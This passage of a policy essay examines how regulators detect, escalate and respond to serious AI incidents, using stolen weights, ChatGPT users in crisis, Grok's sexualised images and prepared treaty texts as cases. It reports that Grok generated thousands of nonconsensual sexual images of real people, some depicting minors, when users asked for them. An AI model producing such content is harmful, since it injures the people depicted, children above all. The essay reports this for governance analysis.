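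Some legal definitions are difficult to use in an emergency. One type of serious incident in the EU AI Act is an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". An engineer reading logs at night can't determine whether that has happened, which can take months of argument in court. Regulators could help by naming measurable signs in advance, such as a hiring system that suddenly rejects most applicants from one ethnic group.

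When model weights are stolen, the missing layer is data, because the developer knows about the theft but other people see the damage. Step 3 avoids this problem by treating the theft itself as the emergency.

Pooling the companies' data would not solve every case, because three of the four linked incidents in the Russian influence campaign left no useful trace in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors pieced the campaign together, sometimes months or years after the events. By then the 30-, 60- and 90-day limits in step 4 had expired, and the framework has no way to reopen them.

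Slow harms made up of many small cases are the hardest to fit into a flowchart. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these signs, and it may be impossible to tell for any one person. Because the chatbot is available around the world, step 6 is satisfied every day. Permanent escalation would soon become meaningless, but ignoring the problem would leave many people at risk.

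Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed an agreed level. For chatbots, the trigger would be an unusual rise in the number or severity of cases. This is sensible, but an alarm triggered only by sudden jumps can miss steady growth. If the figure of 560,000 rose by 2% a month, it would reach about 710,000 in a year without setting off an alarm set for a 10% monthly increase. The starting level could also already be unacceptable, and each company now decides for itself what level is acceptable. Regulators would need to set a ceiling as well as watch for changes.

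### The Grok images

In January 2026, thousands of people on the social network X used Grok, an AI system from X's sister company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. They could do this by replying to someone's post with an instruction. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 such images an hour, including some of children. The research group AI Forensics found that nearly 10% of the content it recovered depicted minors in sexual activities.

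Few people would defend this, and regulators in twelve jurisdictions opened investigations, but each acted separately under its own law. The episode is a hard case because wide agreement that something was wrong did not produce a joint response.

The framework would have escalated the images, but Gomez and colleagues give two different reasons. In their detailed results, the combined harm reaches only level 3, and its presence in many countries triggers escalation at step 6. Elsewhere they put the combined harm at level 4 or 5, which would trigger escalation at step 5b. The disagreement is understandable because the scale has clear numbers for deaths and financial losses but none for humiliation. The scale also gives no extra weight to harm to children, although the law in many countries treats sexual images of them as a separate and more serious offence.

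It is less clear that the regulators needed each other. The same business controlled both the image generator and the network that spread the pictures, so it could have stopped new images by switching off one feature. A single regulator with enough power over the company could have forced it to do so. If the test is whether one actor is enough, this case looks more like the biased hiring tool than the theft of model weights. Step 6 escalates any harm that occurs in two countries, even if containing it doesn't require action abroad, so almost any harmful feature of a global product would qualify.

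Joint action could still have helped in two ways. First, a company facing twelve separate investigations can switch off a feature only in countries where a regulator threatens a large fine, leaving people elsewhere exposed. That would be harder to do if all twelve regulators made the same demand. Second, disabling Grok did not remove images that people had already saved, so victims might need help from websites and police in countries where xAI had no role. An early alert with shared evidence would probably have brought most of these benefits. Waiting for twelve governments to agree on one response might only have given the company more time.

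### What happens after the call

A warning achieves little if nobody who receives it can act on it. In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed this problem in London at the Athens Roundtable, a yearly meeting on AI and the law. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* describes the gaps they identified, though not every participant agreed with every point.

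News reports, social media and lawsuits still bring most incidents to light, so officials often learn about them late. Investigators may then struggle to find out which model was involved or where else it is running. In the earlier hospital chatbot example, the developer knows how the model works and the hospital knows what happened to the patient, but confidentiality clauses in their contracts can stop them from sharing this information. A foreign health ministry that asked whether its own hospitals were at risk might get no useful answer from either.

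Response plans are often written but not practised. Airlines and nuclear plants regularly rehearse emergencies, whereas staff at an AI company may have had one training session, on a model the company no longer sells. National AI safety institutes have much of the technical knowledge but were not designed to enforce rules, and the regulators with legal powers often lack the expertise to use them. The Future Society recommends formal links between institutes and regulators, regular exercises, and emergency powers with explicit thresholds, named leaders and the necessary resources.

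Participants disagreed about how much to require before anything has gone wrong. Some wanted developers to identify plausible accidents and plan for them before release, because certain harms can't be undone. Others thought such duties would be speculative and burdensome, and that opponents would call them overreach. As a compromise, the recommendation makes reporting compulsory for severe incidents and voluntary for near misses. This would keep paperwork down, but a company embarrassed by a near miss has a reason not to report it. Legal protection for those who report could help, as could requiring reports of near misses that involve any of the three emergencies in step 3.

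Most of them favoured common international rules, but some doubted that countries with different resources and attitudes to risk could agree on them. Countries may not need identical laws to pass on a warning. The official dealing with the stolen weights would mostly need a shared form, a secure channel and an up-to-date list of telephone numbers.

### Agreeing on rules before a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, makes a more ambitious proposal. It argues that governments should prepare treaty texts now for use in a serious crisis, in sections that they can combine to suit the event, along with limits on unacceptable uses of AI. They should also decide which conditions would activate emergency powers at home, and keep those powers under democratic control. The paper considers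 binding global rules close to impossible in normal times, because the United States sees little reason to restrict its own industry through a treaty and China will not give outsiders access to confidential model weights. A serious crisis could briefly change what both would accept.

The best evidence for this is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed, so governments could act through them quickly, and new international rules for banks followed. But the circumstances were unusually favourable, because all the major economies suffered at once and experts understood how the trouble spread from bank to bank. An AI crisis might hurt one country and benefit its rival, and engineers might argue for weeks about the cause. Poorer countries also had little influence over the new financial rules, though the rules affected them too.

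In May 2017, the WannaCry malware locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Some British hospitals shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering a web address. This was a best-shot problem, meaning that the outcome depended on the single most effective effort, and informal contacts between experts were more useful than a treaty would have been.

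One objection is that frightened governments make bad rules. They may ban the wrong thing, give officials powers that are hard to take back, or accept a text that the best-prepared lobbyist had ready. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that past crises have not reliably produced good rules, and see this as a reason to prepare. A text that lawyers and engineers have criticised for two years should contain fewer mistakes than one written over a weekend.

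Preparing a treaty in advance avoids hasty drafting, but the decision to adopt it can still be rushed. Ministers may sign a treaty on runaway AI agents after a disaster that had a different cause, because that treaty is already written. The deadlock also affects preparation, since the United States and China may find a draft that neither helped to write no easier to accept in a crisis. The AI agent incidents of summer 2026 were a mild test. New British funding and a voluntary American accord followed within months, but no binding treaty did.

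The case for preparation is strongest for procedures that set out who calls whom, what evidence they send, and who can ask a cloud company to disconnect a dangerous system. Governments can rehearse and correct these steps without first deciding how powerful AI should be allowed to become. Emergency powers need more caution because mistakes in them can outlast the crisis. A power to disconnect a model for 14 days, which lapses unless the legislature renews it, would give officials time to find out what happened before anyone wrote a permanent rule.
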